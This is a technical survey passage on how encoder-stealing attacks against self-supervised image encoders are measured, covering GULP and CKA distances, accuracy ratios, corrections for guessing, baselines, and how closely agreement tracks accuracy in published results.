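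Merging similar classes can lower the accuracy ratio but cannot lower agreement, because two classifiers that give the same detailed label still agree after the merge. For example, the target and the copy might both score 60% on CIFAR100's 100 classes. If the target's errors all fall within the correct broader group and the copy's errors all fall outside it, merging each group into one class raises the target to 100% and leaves the copy at 60%. Almudévar and Ortega show that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on a coarser version of it, but they define similarity as containing the same information about the labels, which is far stricter than equal accuracy. In their own tests on CIFAR100, stitched networks almost always had higher accuracy ratios on the 20 broader groups than on the 100 classes.

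### Comparing probes over all tasks at once

The GULP distance avoids depending on a particular task by covering every regression task. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) first centre each encoder's embeddings and scale them so that the average squared length is 1. They then take the largest root-mean-square difference between the predictions of the two encoders' ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty of $\lambda$ on squared weights). The maximum is over all tasks that assign a number to every image, where the mean square of those numbers is at most 1.

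To calculate the distance, put the embeddings of $M$ images in the rows of $X$ for the target and $Y$ for the copy, and define

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + M\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top$$

with $K_Y$ defined in the same way. If $z$ lists the correct numbers for a task, $K_X z$ lists the ridge regression's predictions on the same images. The two encoders' predictions differ by $(K_X - K_Y)z$, and the formula that Boix-Adserà and colleagues derive amounts to

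$$d_\lambda = \lVert K_X - K_Y \rVert_F$$

The largest difference over all tasks is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $K_X - K_Y$, but this formula takes the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues, so it gives only an upper bound on the quantity it is meant to compute. If the encoders differed by 0.1 on each of 100 unrelated tasks and agreed on everything else, the largest difference would be 0.1 and the formula would give 1. If the value is small, no task of this kind separates the encoders by much, but a large value could come from one big difference or many small ones. A researcher who wants the worst case can compute the largest absolute eigenvalue instead.

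The penalty $\lambda$ determines which differences between the embeddings affect the distance. In a direction where the embeddings have variance $s$, ridge regression multiplies an unpenalised prediction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this factor is 0.91 for a variance of 0.1 and 0.01 for a variance of 0.0001, so the second direction hardly affects the distance. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that for any positive $\lambda$ the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one set of embeddings into the other. With $\lambda = 0$, any invertible linear map gives a distance of zero. Regularisation affects a single probe in the same way.

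Suppose the numbers in $z$ are random, with variance 1 and no correlation between images. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that the squared difference between the two encoders' predictions, summed over all images, is then on average exactly $\lVert K_X - K_Y \rVert_F^2$. They also show that several measures of geometry are averages of the same type with different penalties on the probes.

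| Measure | Probe it corresponds to | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | A penalty so heavy that high-variance directions dominate | Rotation, reflection, overall scaling |
| GULP with $\lambda > 0$ | Ridge regression | Rotation, reflection, overall scaling |
| CCA, or GULP with $\lambda = 0$ | No penalty | Every invertible linear map |

The contrast between "geometric" measures and probes is partly a matter of presentation, because CKA already measures how well the predictions of linear probes align, averaged over random tasks instead of tested on a chosen one. It doesn't measure whether those predictions are accurate on any task a customer has.

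Procrustes distance, which compares embeddings after the best rotation, is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between probes, provided that both measures use the same normalisation. A small average difference between probes guarantees less about Procrustes distance when the difference between $K_X$ and $K_Y$ is spread over more directions, because many small differences can add up to a large distance while barely affecting an average probe. Suppose the average squared difference between probes is 0.01, on a scale where Procrustes distance can't exceed 1.41. If the difference between $K_X$ and $K_Y$ is concentrated in effectively two directions, the Procrustes distance is at most 0.38. If it is spread over 50, the distance can be as high as 0.84.

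Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested their measure, GULP, on 37 networks trained on ImageNet. They labelled 5,000 images with random numbers, fitted a ridge regression on each network's embeddings, and measured how much each pair of networks differed in its predictions on 3,000 test images. For every ridge penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs closest to the measured ranking. This test favours GULP, because its formula averages over exactly such random tasks. On a real task, predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces, GULP did far better than the older measures at the largest and smallest penalties. At the two penalties in between, its best version did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance.

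The more serious limitation for encoder theft is that the theory covers regression, while researchers usually train logistic probes to predict classes. Boix-Adserà and colleagues report that GULP did not predict how logistic probes would differ in preliminary experiments. Harvey and colleagues also leave classifiers to future work. A small GULP distance is therefore good evidence that two encoders support similar regressions, but only suggestive evidence about the accuracy ratio on traffic signs.

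A small distance isn't evidence of theft either. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained 16 networks on CIFAR10 from different random starting points. With a large enough penalty, the average GULP distance between them fell steadily during training, though none had copied another.

Random labels are also a poor model of what customers want, because two nearly identical photographs of a dog get unrelated labels. Harvey and colleagues' framework can account for such similarities with a matrix $K_z$, which records how strongly the labels of each pair of images tend to go together. The average agreement between the probes' predictions then becomes the trace of $K_X K_z K_Y$. For an encoder whose customers mostly sort product photographs, $K_z$ could have high values for pairs that show the same type of product. The researcher would no longer need labels for one particular task, but she would have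 to decide in advance which images count as similar for the likely tasks.

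## How results are reported across datasets

GULP covers every regression task at once, but papers on encoder theft nearly always report a few named tasks in a table. Each row is one copy, each column is one downstream dataset, and each cell gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on that copy's embeddings. Another row gives the target's accuracies for reference. Judging a copy from the whole table is harder than reading one cell, because the judgement depends on which datasets the researchers include, how they summarise the accuracies and what they compare the copy with.

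### Reading one row

Dziedzic and colleagues made eleven copies of an encoder trained on ImageNet and scored each on five tasks. Their best copy overall used 250,000 ImageNet images as queries.

| Task | Target | Copy | Difference in points | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.33% | 80.0% | 10.33 | 88.6% |
| CIFAR100 | 71.45% | 57.0% | 14.45 | 79.8% |
| STL10 | 94.9% | 85.8% | 9.1 | 90.4% |
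| SVHN | 79.39% | 71.5% | 7.89 | 90.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 90.2% | 1.7 | 98.2% |

In their conclusion, they say the copy comes within 1% of the target on simple tasks like Fashion-MNIST and falls up to 17% short on harder ones like CIFAR100. Neither number matches their results. The closest copy on Fashion-MNIST, made with 200,000 queries, scored 90.5%, 1.4 points below the target. On CIFAR100, the best copy is 14.45 points below the target (20% in relative terms), and the next best is 18.05 points below (25%). The conclusion's figures may come from an earlier round of experiments. The errors are small, but anyone who cites the conclusion instead of the table will repeat them.

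They also say that an attacker needs fewer than a fifth as many queries as the target had training images. The best copy used 21% as many queries as the 1.2 million training images they count. The copy made with 200,000 queries is below a fifth, at 17%, but it scored only 48.3% on house numbers (SVHN). So the best accuracies and the claim about queries come from different rows.

### Why one column misleads

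Two of the eleven copies were trained with the same 50,000 CIFAR10 images as queries but with different losses. One was trained to minimise the squared error between its embeddings and the target's. The other was trained with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that also pushes the copy's embedding of an image away from the embeddings of other images.

| Task | Squared-error copy | Contrastive copy |
|---|---|---|
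| CIFAR10 | 75.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR100 | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| STL10 | 27.3% | 56.8% |
| SVHN | 48.7% | 51.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61.7% | 82.1% |

The squared-error copy scores 14 points higher than the other on CIFAR10 but almost 30 points lower on STL10, so a researcher who tested on only one dataset could prefer either copy. Both datasets show animals and vehicles, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. The squared-error copy may have learned to match the target only on pictures that look like its queries.

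The problem could also lie in the probe. For this target, Dziedzic and colleagues trained probes with one learning rate and batches of 256 images. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so one pass through them takes 20 steps, compared with 195 for CIFAR10. The other squared-error copies also have erratic scores on STL10, with 49.5%, 27.1% and 47.8% for 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 queries from the ImageNet training set. Probes that hadn't finished training could produce scores like these, and tuning the probe for each copy would show whether they did.

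The contrastive copies have a similar oddity on house numbers:

| Queries | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 65.2% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| 200,000 | 79.0% | 48.3% |
| 250,000 | 80.0% | 71.5% |

It would be strange for an encoder to get 13 points worse on one task while improving by 11 on another, and then to recover with a few more queries. Sampling error is about 0.3 points on a test set of this size, too small to explain the dip. The cause could be a bad training run, a badly fitted probe, a typing error or a real effect. Repeating the run would help to identify it, but Dziedzic and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for their accuracies, although they give a spread for a detection method's error rates in the same paper.

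The published results give only hints of how much repeated runs vary. In one test of a defence, two rows seem to describe the same undefended attack, with accuracies of 53.1% and 52.2%. Liu and colleagues report 79.43% in one table and 79.17% in another for what appears to be the same attack scored on traffic signs. If differences of under a point are typical, a fall of 13 points is unlikely to be ordinary variation, but two pairs of runs are weak evidence that such small differences are typical.

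### Tasks that almost any encoder solves

Liu and colleagues trained three target encoders, one of them on Food101 (a set of photographs of dishes), and copied each using ImageNet images. Each cell below gives the target's accuracy followed by the copy's.

| Task | Target trained on STL10 | Target trained on Food101 | Target trained on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.63% / 97.74% | 97.92% / 97.97% | 97.90% / 97.95% |
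| Fashion-MNIST | 89.98% / 90.35% | 89.88% / 90.63% | 89.44% / 90.34% |
| SVHN | 56.97% / 73.50% | 62.22% / 77.50% | 59.63% / 77.04% |
| GTSRB | 74.97% / 74.57% | 79.69% / 78.12% | 80.67% / 79.43% |

All six encoders score within 0.34 points of one another on handwritten digits, so the MNIST row can't distinguish a good copy from a bad one. It can't distinguish a copy from an untrained network either, because Alain and Bengio's linear probe classified about 98% of these digits correctly using a layer with random weights. Fashion-MNIST is only slightly more informative, with all six encoders between 89.4% and 90.7%.

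Wu and colleagues show this saturation more clearly. They ran a plain attack against their own target, which was trained on CIFAR10. The attack only matches the target's embeddings on the query images. The copy's accuracy ratio was 96% on MNIST and 20% on traffic signs.

When accuracy is close to 100%, it helps to compare the number of errors too, because the ratio of two accuracies can make a large gap look small. On MNIST, a classifier built on Liu and colleagues' copy of OpenAI's CLIP encoder scored 96.56%, and one built on CLIP itself scored 98.66%. The copy reached 98% of CLIP's accuracy, but its classifier made 344 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, compared with 134 for the classifier built on CLIP.

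Harder tasks avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues also scored copies on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), Food101, and CUB-200-2011, where the task is to identify a bird's species. Their own attack, the strongest in their comparison, reached ratios of 95%, 80% and 57%, respectively. On the easier MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB and SVHN, its ratios against the target trained on CIFAR10 were all between 99% and 102%, so results on those four datasets alone would have suggested that the copy performed as well as the target.

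### Copies that score higher than the target

On house numbers, each of the three copies that Liu and colleagues made scored at least 15 points higher than its target. The copy of the STL10 target scored 73.50% and the target itself 56.97%, a ratio of 129%. The two classifiers therefore disagree on at least 16.5% of the test images.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their queries resembled house numbers more than the targets' training images did, but some of their results don't fit this explanation well. STL10's images come from ImageNet, so the STL10 target and its copy learned from images with the same source, yet the ratio for this pair is as high as any in the table. In the reverse arrangement, where they used queries from STL10 to copy an encoder trained on ImageNet, the copy scored 78.56% on house numbers and its target 72.73%.

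Wu and colleagues made a copy that scored higher on house numbers (SVHN) when they queried the target with Tiny ImageNet images than when they queried it with house numbers. They used 2,500 images of each kind, with ten altered crops of every image. The Tiny ImageNet copy scored 73.74% on SVHN, and the SVHN copy scored 68.78%. Dziedzic and colleagues found some evidence that resemblance helps. Copying a CIFAR10 encoder with a contrastive loss, they reached 73.1% on SVHN with 10,000 house-number queries and 69.6% with 9,000 CIFAR10 queries, while the target scored 65.1%. Variety among the queries probably matters as well as resemblance. Liu and colleagues also used a deeper network for the copies than for the targets, which may account for some of the gain.

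A target's low score on a task also makes the ratio hard to read as queries increase. Dziedzic and colleagues continued the experiment with house-number queries:

| Queries | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| 5,000 | 50.5% | 72.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 73.1% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| 50,000 | 71.8% | 67.1% |
| Target | 79.0% | 65.1% |

As the number of queries increased from 10,000 to 50,000, the copy's accuracy moved towards the target's on both tasks. It rose on CIFAR10 and fell on SVHN, from 112% of the target's accuracy to 103%. Judged by SVHN alone, the copy made with 10,000 queries is the best, but the one made with 50,000 may well be more faithful to the target, including its weaknesses.

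### Real services and their costs

Liu and colleagues also copied three encoders that others had trained: CLIP, Clarifai's paid service, and an encoder that Google trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the target's accuracy, the copy's accuracy, and their reported ratio.

| Task | Google's ImageNet encoder | CLIP | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.18% / 98.70% (101%) | 98.66% / 96.56% (98%) | 97.39% / 97.04% (100%) |
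| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49% / 89.91% (98%) | 90.37% / 84.75% (94%) | 89.57% / 88.15% (98%) |
| SVHN | 72.73% / 78.56% (108%) | 70.87% / 71.27% (101%) | 67.21% / 68.42% (102%) |
| GTSRB | 75.29% / 76.96% (102%) | 80.46% / 74.50% (93%) | 61.00% / 58.16% (95%) |

Copying Clarifai's encoder took $16 of queries and about six minutes of training, while classifying the four datasets through the paid service cost $931.60. Both sums are customer fees, so they show what a thief saves on fees, not what Clarifai spent to build the encoder. Training CLIP took 255,744 processor-hours, while copying it took 113,000 queries and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor. The queries were free because CLIP is public, but they would have cost about $362 at Clarifai's price.

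The ratios are high, but these four tasks may not test what makes the services valuable. Clarifai's encoder scored 61.00% on traffic signs, while the independent encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on only 2,500 images scored 71.40%. The two experiments used different image sizes, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a customer who wanted to recognise traffic signs would have had little reason to buy Clarifai's embeddings, so a copy that matches them on this task hasn't necessarily captured much that is valuable.

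### Difference, ratio and correction for guessing

One advantage of the ratio over the raw accuracies is that it partly cancels effects common to both encoders. When Liu and colleagues trained their downstream classifiers for 100 epochs instead of 500, the target's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 80.67% to 65.47% and the copy's from 79.43% to 62.45%. Both accuracies fell by at least 15 points, but the ratio fell only from 98% to 95%.

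Dividing the copy's accuracy by the target's also has a weakness, because the ratio can rise when the target gets worse. One defence rounds every number in an embedding to one decimal place, for both customers and thieves. In a test with a target trained on CIFAR10, this lowered the copy's accuracy from 79.43% to 77.05% and the target's from 80.67% to 72.87%. The ratio rose from 98% to 106% because the target lost more accuracy than the copy.

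Neither the ratio nor the difference accounts for guessing. A natural correction is to subtract the accuracy $c$ that guessing would achieve from both scores:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SA} - c}{\mathrm{TA} - c}$$

One copy that Dziedzic and colleagues made of the ImageNet target scored 13.1% on STL10, where the target scored 94.9%. The raw ratio is 14%. With ten equally common classes $c$ is 10%, and the corrected ratio is $3.1 / 84.9$, or about 4%. If $r$ is the raw ratio, the correction changes it by

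$$-\frac{c\,(1-r)}{\mathrm{TA}-c}$$

This is small when the copy is nearly as accurate as the target, when there are many classes, or when the target is far more accurate than guessing. It matters most for poor copies on tasks with few classes.

On a dataset with uneven classes, $c$ can be either the accuracy expected from random guessing or the share of the most common class, and the second is safer. Another target, which Dziedzic and colleagues trained on SVHN, scored 80.5% on that dataset. A copy they made with a loss called Barlow scored 19.4%, a raw ratio of 24%. Setting $c$ to the 10% expected from random guessing gives a corrected ratio of 13%. But always answering "1" scores about 20%, so the copy's probe did no better than a rule that ignores the image, and the corrected ratio should be about zero.

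The correction makes results for weak targets harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues copied a target built on MobileNetV2, a small network. The target scored 27.54% on SVHN and the copy scored 58.54%, a raw ratio of 213%. Subtracting 20% from both scores raises the ratio to just over 500%, because the denominator falls to 7.54 points. Neither ratio means much when the target scores barely above chance.

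The table below summarizes the results for the copy made with 250,000 queries in four ways. The corrected ratio uses $c = 20\%$ for SVHN, and the last column is the copy's error rate divided by the target's.

| Task | Difference in points | Ratio | Corrected ratio | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10.33 | 88.6% | 87.1% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR100 | 14.45 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 1.5 |
| STL10 | 9.1 | 90.4% | 89.3% | 2.8 |
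| SVHN | 7.89 | 90.1% | 86.7% | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.7 | 98.2% | 97.9% | 1.2 |

Which task the copy did worst on depends on the summary used. CIFAR100 is its worst task by difference and by both ratios, but STL10 is the worst by errors, because the target made so few there. The copy did better on SVHN than on STL10 by difference and by errors, but worse by both ratios. The right summary depends on the reader's purpose. A customer who has to fix each mistake by hand cares about errors, whereas someone who wants to know how much of the target's advantage over guessing the copy kept needs the corrected ratio. Readers can calculate all four summaries from the two accuracies and $c$, so a paper that reports both accuracies lets them choose.

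### Averages over tasks

An average across datasets depends on which datasets are included. Wu and colleagues compared attacks by their average ratio over seven datasets. Their attack averaged 89.8% with 2,500 queries, while the attack of Sha and colleagues averaged 88.5% with 250,000. Wu and colleagues present this 1.22-point lead as an improvement in accuracy, in addition to the reduction in queries.

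Their copy's lead in accuracy comes from three related datasets. It was ahead by 3.4 points on CIFAR10, 3.6 on CIFAR100 and 2.2 on STL10, which all contain photographs of everyday subjects and overlap a lot. On the other four datasets, their attack averages 96.2% and Sha and colleagues' averages 96.3%. Their attack does use fewer queries, but its overall advantage in accuracy depends on counting three similar tasks separately among the seven.

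A single extreme ratio can also dominate. The copy of the MobileNetV2 target had these four results:

| Task | Target | Copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.56% | 94.53% | 104% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.69% | 83.38% | 107% |
| GTSRB | 33.88% | 24.00% | 71% |
| SVHN | 27.54% | 58.54% | 213% |

The average ratio of the copy's accuracy to the target's is 124%, the ratio of their average accuracies is 113%, and the median ratio is 106%. All three are above 100%, even though the copy loses almost a third of the target's accuracy on traffic signs. Reporting the lowest ratio beside the average would show this loss, which matters because a gain on one task doesn't help a customer who needs the model for another.

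### Queries that overlap with the test

A copy can look better on a dataset that also supplied its queries. In the extreme case, Dziedzic and colleagues copied their SVHN target using embeddings and correct labels for 9,000 images from the SVHN test set. The copy scored 92.1% on SVHN, where the target scored 80.5%, but only 42.3% on CIFAR10, where the target scored 57.5%.

If Dziedzic and colleagues used the standard test set of 26,032 images, the queries made up 35% of it. Even a copy that got all of those right would need 88% accuracy on the rest to reach 92.1%. So memorising the answers can't explain the whole gain, and the copy probably learned things about digits from the labels that the target hadn't learned. Either way, the extra accuracy did not come from the target. The same attack on the CIFAR10 target scored 78.5% on CIFAR10, and they attribute that good result to the labels.

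Overlap without labels helps less, and sometimes not at all. When Wu and colleagues compared sources of query images, again with ten queries for each of 2,500 images, they also scored the copies on traffic signs. Querying with traffic signs gave 54.84%, while Tiny ImageNet gave 62.75%. On CIFAR10, the matching queries did better, with 81.33% for CIFAR10 and 79.39% for Tiny ImageNet. A narrow set of images seems to reveal too little of the target's behaviour for the overlap to compensate.

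Overlap can also occur after training. Because Wu and colleagues used CIFAR10 to choose which version of each copy to keep, their CIFAR10 scores are probably a little too high. They treated all the attacks alike, so the comparison between attacks is still reasonably fair.

### What to compare a copy with

Guessing is a very low standard for an encoder. A better reference is an independent encoder trained on the query images alone. Liu and colleagues report this baseline for two sizes of query set, using their CIFAR10 target, which scored 80.67% on traffic signs. If BA is the baseline's accuracy, the share of the gap between baseline and target that the theft closed is

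$$\frac{\mathrm{SA} - \mathrm{BA}}{\mathrm{TA} - \mathrm{BA}}$$

| Images | Trained on the images alone | Copy made with the full attack | Ratio to target | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 66.42% | 77.73% | 96% | 79% |
| 2,500 | 71.40% | 79.17% | 98% | 84% |

The ratios make the theft look almost complete, partly because the baseline already has ratios of 82% and 89%. The benefit of querying fell from 11.3 points with 1,500 images to 7.8 with 2,500, because the baseline improved with more images. The copy of CLIP used 113,000 images, enough to train a fairly good encoder without queries, but Liu and colleagues report no such baseline for CLIP or the other two outside encoders. They also report it only for traffic signs, which leaves the high scores on house numbers (SVHN) unexplained. If an encoder trained on the query images alone also reached 75% on SVHN, querying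 the target would have added nothing to the accuracy on that dataset.

An encoder with random weights is an easier reference to produce, because it needs no training. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, which concerns models for networks of linked items, treats this baseline as an attack in which the thief freezes a random encoder and trains only a classifier on top of it. In a plot of the embeddings, the random encoder's output forms clearly separated clusters for the different classes, much like a trained encoder's. None of the accuracy tables from Dziedzic and colleagues, Liu and colleagues or Wu and colleagues has a row for random weights, although one would help in judging the copies that scored near 13% or 20%.

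A public encoder is a third possibility. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) studies how an attacker can identify the public encoder behind a classification service. To show that this knowledge is useful, it compares a classifier built on the correct encoder with one built on a wrong candidate and with a network trained from scratch. The same comparison would suit stolen encoders. If a public encoder performs as well as the stolen copy, the thief gained little, even if the copy closely matches its target.

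### Reporting practice since 2024

Later papers mostly keep the same table, and the results don't carry over well from one paper to another. Liu and colleagues report a ratio of 98% on traffic signs for a copy of an encoder trained on CIFAR10. Wu and colleagues ran the same attack with the same number of queries on their own CIFAR10 encoder and got 64%. On SVHN, the two papers report 129% and 92%, respectively.

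Several settings differed. Wu and colleagues used a linear probe instead of a network with hidden layers, trained it for 100 epochs instead of 500, drew the queries from Tiny ImageNet and used a smaller network for the copy. The shorter training of the classifier is unlikely to be the main cause, since it lowered the ratio by only three points when Liu and colleagues tried it. No one has varied the other settings one at a time, so a ratio of 98% in one paper and 94% in another does not show which attack is better.

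Some papers leave out the target's accuracy. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on services that distort their embeddings as a defence. Its main table gives the accuracy of each copy but not of the target, so a reader can't calculate a ratio or tell how much the defence hurt paying customers. The omission also matters in the introduction, which supports the claim that such defences work by citing a result from Liu and colleagues in which a copy's accuracy fell from 78.12% to 42.07%. In that experiment the defence also lowered the target's accuracy from 79.69% to 49.49%, so the service became much worse for its customers while the copy still had 85% of the target's accuracy.

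Headline figures are often the best case. Ren and colleagues say that their method raises a copy's accuracy by up to 24.63%. This is the difference between 95.87% and 71.24% on MNIST, for the weakest of the three attacks they improved, against a combination of two defences. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the same attack gained 4.5 points when the defence rounded the embeddings. *Data-Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) likewise summarises its results as an improvement of "up to 6.20%". Without the dataset and the two accuracies, a reader can't tell whether that gain is typical or whether it is in percentage points.

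Researchers repeat experiments more often than they used to, but they don't always report how much the results varied. Ren and colleagues average ten runs of each experiment but give no measure of spread, so a reader can't judge whether a gain of four points exceeds the usual variation. Wu and colleagues mention averaging three runs for one small comparison of losses. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* gives standard deviations for every accuracy and for fidelity. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* reports the accuracy of each stolen model alongside the share of test images on which the two classifiers agree.

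## Experiments that measure both accuracy and agreement

Sha and colleagues report both accuracy and prediction agreement for the same copies. They trained target encoders on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using the self-supervised methods SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. They used CIFAR10, STL10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN both as sources of queries and as downstream tasks. They measured agreement between the labels given by two linear probes, one trained on the target's embeddings and one on the copy's.

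"Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!" compares a conventional attack with its own, Cont-Steal. The conventional attack trains the copy to minimise the squared difference between its embeddings and the target's. Cont-Steal makes two altered views of each query image and sends one to the target and the other to the copy. Its contrastive loss pulls the copy's embedding towards the target's embedding of the same image and away from both encoders' embeddings of other images. With a MoCo target trained on CIFAR10 and queries from STL10, the Cont-Steal copy agreed with the target on 84.1% of CIFAR10 test images, and the conventional copy on 47.9%. The altered images may account for part of that gain, since the conventional attack doesn't use them.

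They also copied the whole classifier (the encoder plus its probe) using the labels or class scores it outputs. The table shows agreement on CIFAR10 for a SimCLR target, with one column per query set.

| What the thief learned from | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 71% | 37% | 19% | 17% |
| Class scores | 74% | 39% | 21% | 17% |
| Embeddings, conventional attack | 79% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
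| Embeddings, Cont-Steal | 85% | 83% | 70% | 69% |

Several of these copies are close to useless, since two unrelated classifiers would agree on about 10% of the images in a balanced ten-class task.

For five attacks on a CIFAR10 target, Sha and colleagues give exact values of both measures, again on the CIFAR10 task:

| Attack | Agreement / accuracy, CIFAR10 queries | Agreement / accuracy, STL10 queries |
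|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 21.3% / 20.3% | 17.8% / 16.2% |
| Conventional | 78.5% / 79.0% | 49.9% / 50.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% / 80.8% | 76.6% / 76.7% |
| InfoNCE | 82.6% / 82.8% | 80.6% / 79.7% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% / 85.4% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

Both measures put the five attacks in the same order for both query sets, and they never differ by more than 1.6 points. From results like these, Sha and colleagues conclude that accuracy and agreement are highly correlated and that agreement can also serve to evaluate an attack. They plot one against the other for many copies and fit the line

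$$\text{accuracy} = 0.940 \times \text{agreement}$$

### Why the two numbers stay close

Much of this correlation is arithmetic. Let $r$ be the share of test images that both probes get right, $c$ the share that only the copy's probe gets right, and $s$ the share on which both give the same wrong label. The copy's accuracy is $r + c$ and its agreement with the target is $r + s$, so

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = c - s$$

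Both $c$ and $s$ count images that the target's probe gets wrong. If the target's accuracy is $a$, their sum is at most $1 - a$, so the copy's accuracy and agreement differ by at most $1 - a$.

In an experiment on watermarks, Sha and colleagues report that an unmarked SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 scored 87.1% on the CIFAR10 task. With a target this accurate, a copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target must be within 12.9 points of each other, even if the copy only guesses. The same encoder scored 49.2% on house numbers (SVHN), where the two measures could differ by up to 50.8 points. Finding that they are close on CIFAR10 is therefore weak evidence that they would be close on SVHN.

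The same equation limits how many of the target's mistakes a copy can have reproduced. The Cont-Steal copy made with CIFAR10 queries had an accuracy of 85.4% and an agreement of 84.5%, so $c$ exceeds $s$ by 0.9 points. If its target scored 87.1%, $c + s$ is at most 12.9%, so $s$ is at most 6.0% and the copy repeated fewer than half of the target's errors. Most of the 84.5% agreement comes from images that both probes classify correctly, and an independent encoder with a good probe would also get many of those right. Sha and colleagues don't report how often such an encoder's probe agrees with the target's, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to the theft.

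When a paper leaves out a copy's accuracy, agreement and the target's accuracy can be used together to calculate a range for it. Sha and colleagues report the accuracy of three public encoders, but only agreement for their copies. Their copy of ViT, a transformer-based image encoder, agreed with its target on 96.7% of CIFAR10 images. The target scored 89.6%, so the copy must have scored between 86.3% and 92.9%. Their copy of MAE agreed with its target on 71.2% of images, and the target scored 90.0%, so the copy must have scored between 61.2% and 81.2%.

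### What the fitted line can't describe

A copy that agrees with its target on every image has the same accuracy as the target. The fitted line gives an accuracy of 94.0% at full agreement, which can be correct only if the target also scores 94.0%. The unmarked SimCLR encoder scored well below that on all four tasks. The table shows what accuracy a copy could have on each task if it agreed with this encoder on 90% of images, where the line gives 84.6%.

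| Task | Target's accuracy | Possible accuracy of a copy with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 87.1% | 77.1% to 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 75.0% to 95.0% |
| STL10 | 73.3% | 63.3% to 83.3% |
| SVHN | 49.2% | 39.2% to 59.2% |

On STL10 and SVHN, no copy of this target could fall on the line at that level of agreement. Each target and task needs a separate curve that ends at the target's accuracy.

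Sha and colleagues don't state which downstream tasks the points in their plot come from, but the plot probably covers more than CIFAR10. They publish exact values for 38 pairs of agreement and accuracy, at least 30 of them for CIFAR10, and 37 of the 38 lie above the line. A least-squares line through the origin must have points on both sides, so the plot must also include many copies whose accuracy is well below their agreement. These are most likely copies tested on tasks where the target itself is weak, such as house numbers.

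The plot also pools failed copies with successful ones. A group of failures near 10% or 20% and a group of successes near 80% will produce a strong correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. Correlation across the whole range shows that both measures separate working copies from broken ones, which is much easier than ranking two working copies.

### Choosing between good copies

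One experiment by Sha and colleagues is a harder test of whether agreement and accuracy rank copies in the same order. They copied four CIFAR10 targets, all built on ResNet18 networks, using five network designs for the copies of each. All twenty copies work fairly well, with accuracies between 78.3% and 85.6%. Comparing copies of the same target gives ten pairs per target, or forty in all. Agreement and accuracy rank the two copies in the same order in 34 pairs and in opposite orders in three. In the other three pairs, the copies are tied on one of the measures.

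That is better than the objection about pooling suggests, but many of the pairs are easy because two of the designs, DenseNet161 and MobileNetV2, usually made worse copies. Among the twelve copies that use ResNet designs, which are closer together, the correlation between agreement and accuracy is about 0.58, compared with more than 0.99 across all 38 published pairs. The lower figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from twelve copies of four different targets, but it does show how much the pooled figure depends on the failures.

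The copies of the BYOL target include the clearest exceptions:

| Design of the copy | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 84.5% | 82.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.9% | 84.7% |

The first two copies agree with the target equally often, but one is 2.1 points more accurate. The MobileNetV2 copy agrees with the target slightly less often than the DenseNet161 copy does, but is 2.6 points more accurate. By the equation above, the DenseNet161 copy repeats more of the target's mistakes than it corrects, by 2.4 points, while the MobileNetV2 copy corrects more than it repeats, by 0.8 points. The DenseNet161 copy might therefore be preferable as a stand-in for the target, but the MobileNetV2 copy is the better choice for getting correct labels.

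Such small differences are uncertain, because a gap of two points in accuracy or agreement between two good copies could come from random choices made in training. Sha and colleagues give no error bars, and they report two agreement figures, 81.2% and 83.2%, for what appears to be the same attack on a SimCLR target, with STL10 queries and the CIFAR10 task.

Accuracy and fidelity also rose together for graph encoders in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* when the attack included self-supervised training rather than training on the query data alone.

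### Agreement of labels and agreement of vectors

Sha and colleagues describe agreement as evaluating the similarity of the two encoders "in downstream tasks". Their own results show how far this can be from agreement between the embeddings. To test an ownership check proposed by Dziedzic and colleagues, they calculated its cosine and mutual information scores for an encoder copied from a CIFAR10 target with SVHN images:

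| Encoder | Mutual information | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | 0.412 | 0.393 |
| Stolen copy after fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Independent encoder | 0.11 | 0.00 |

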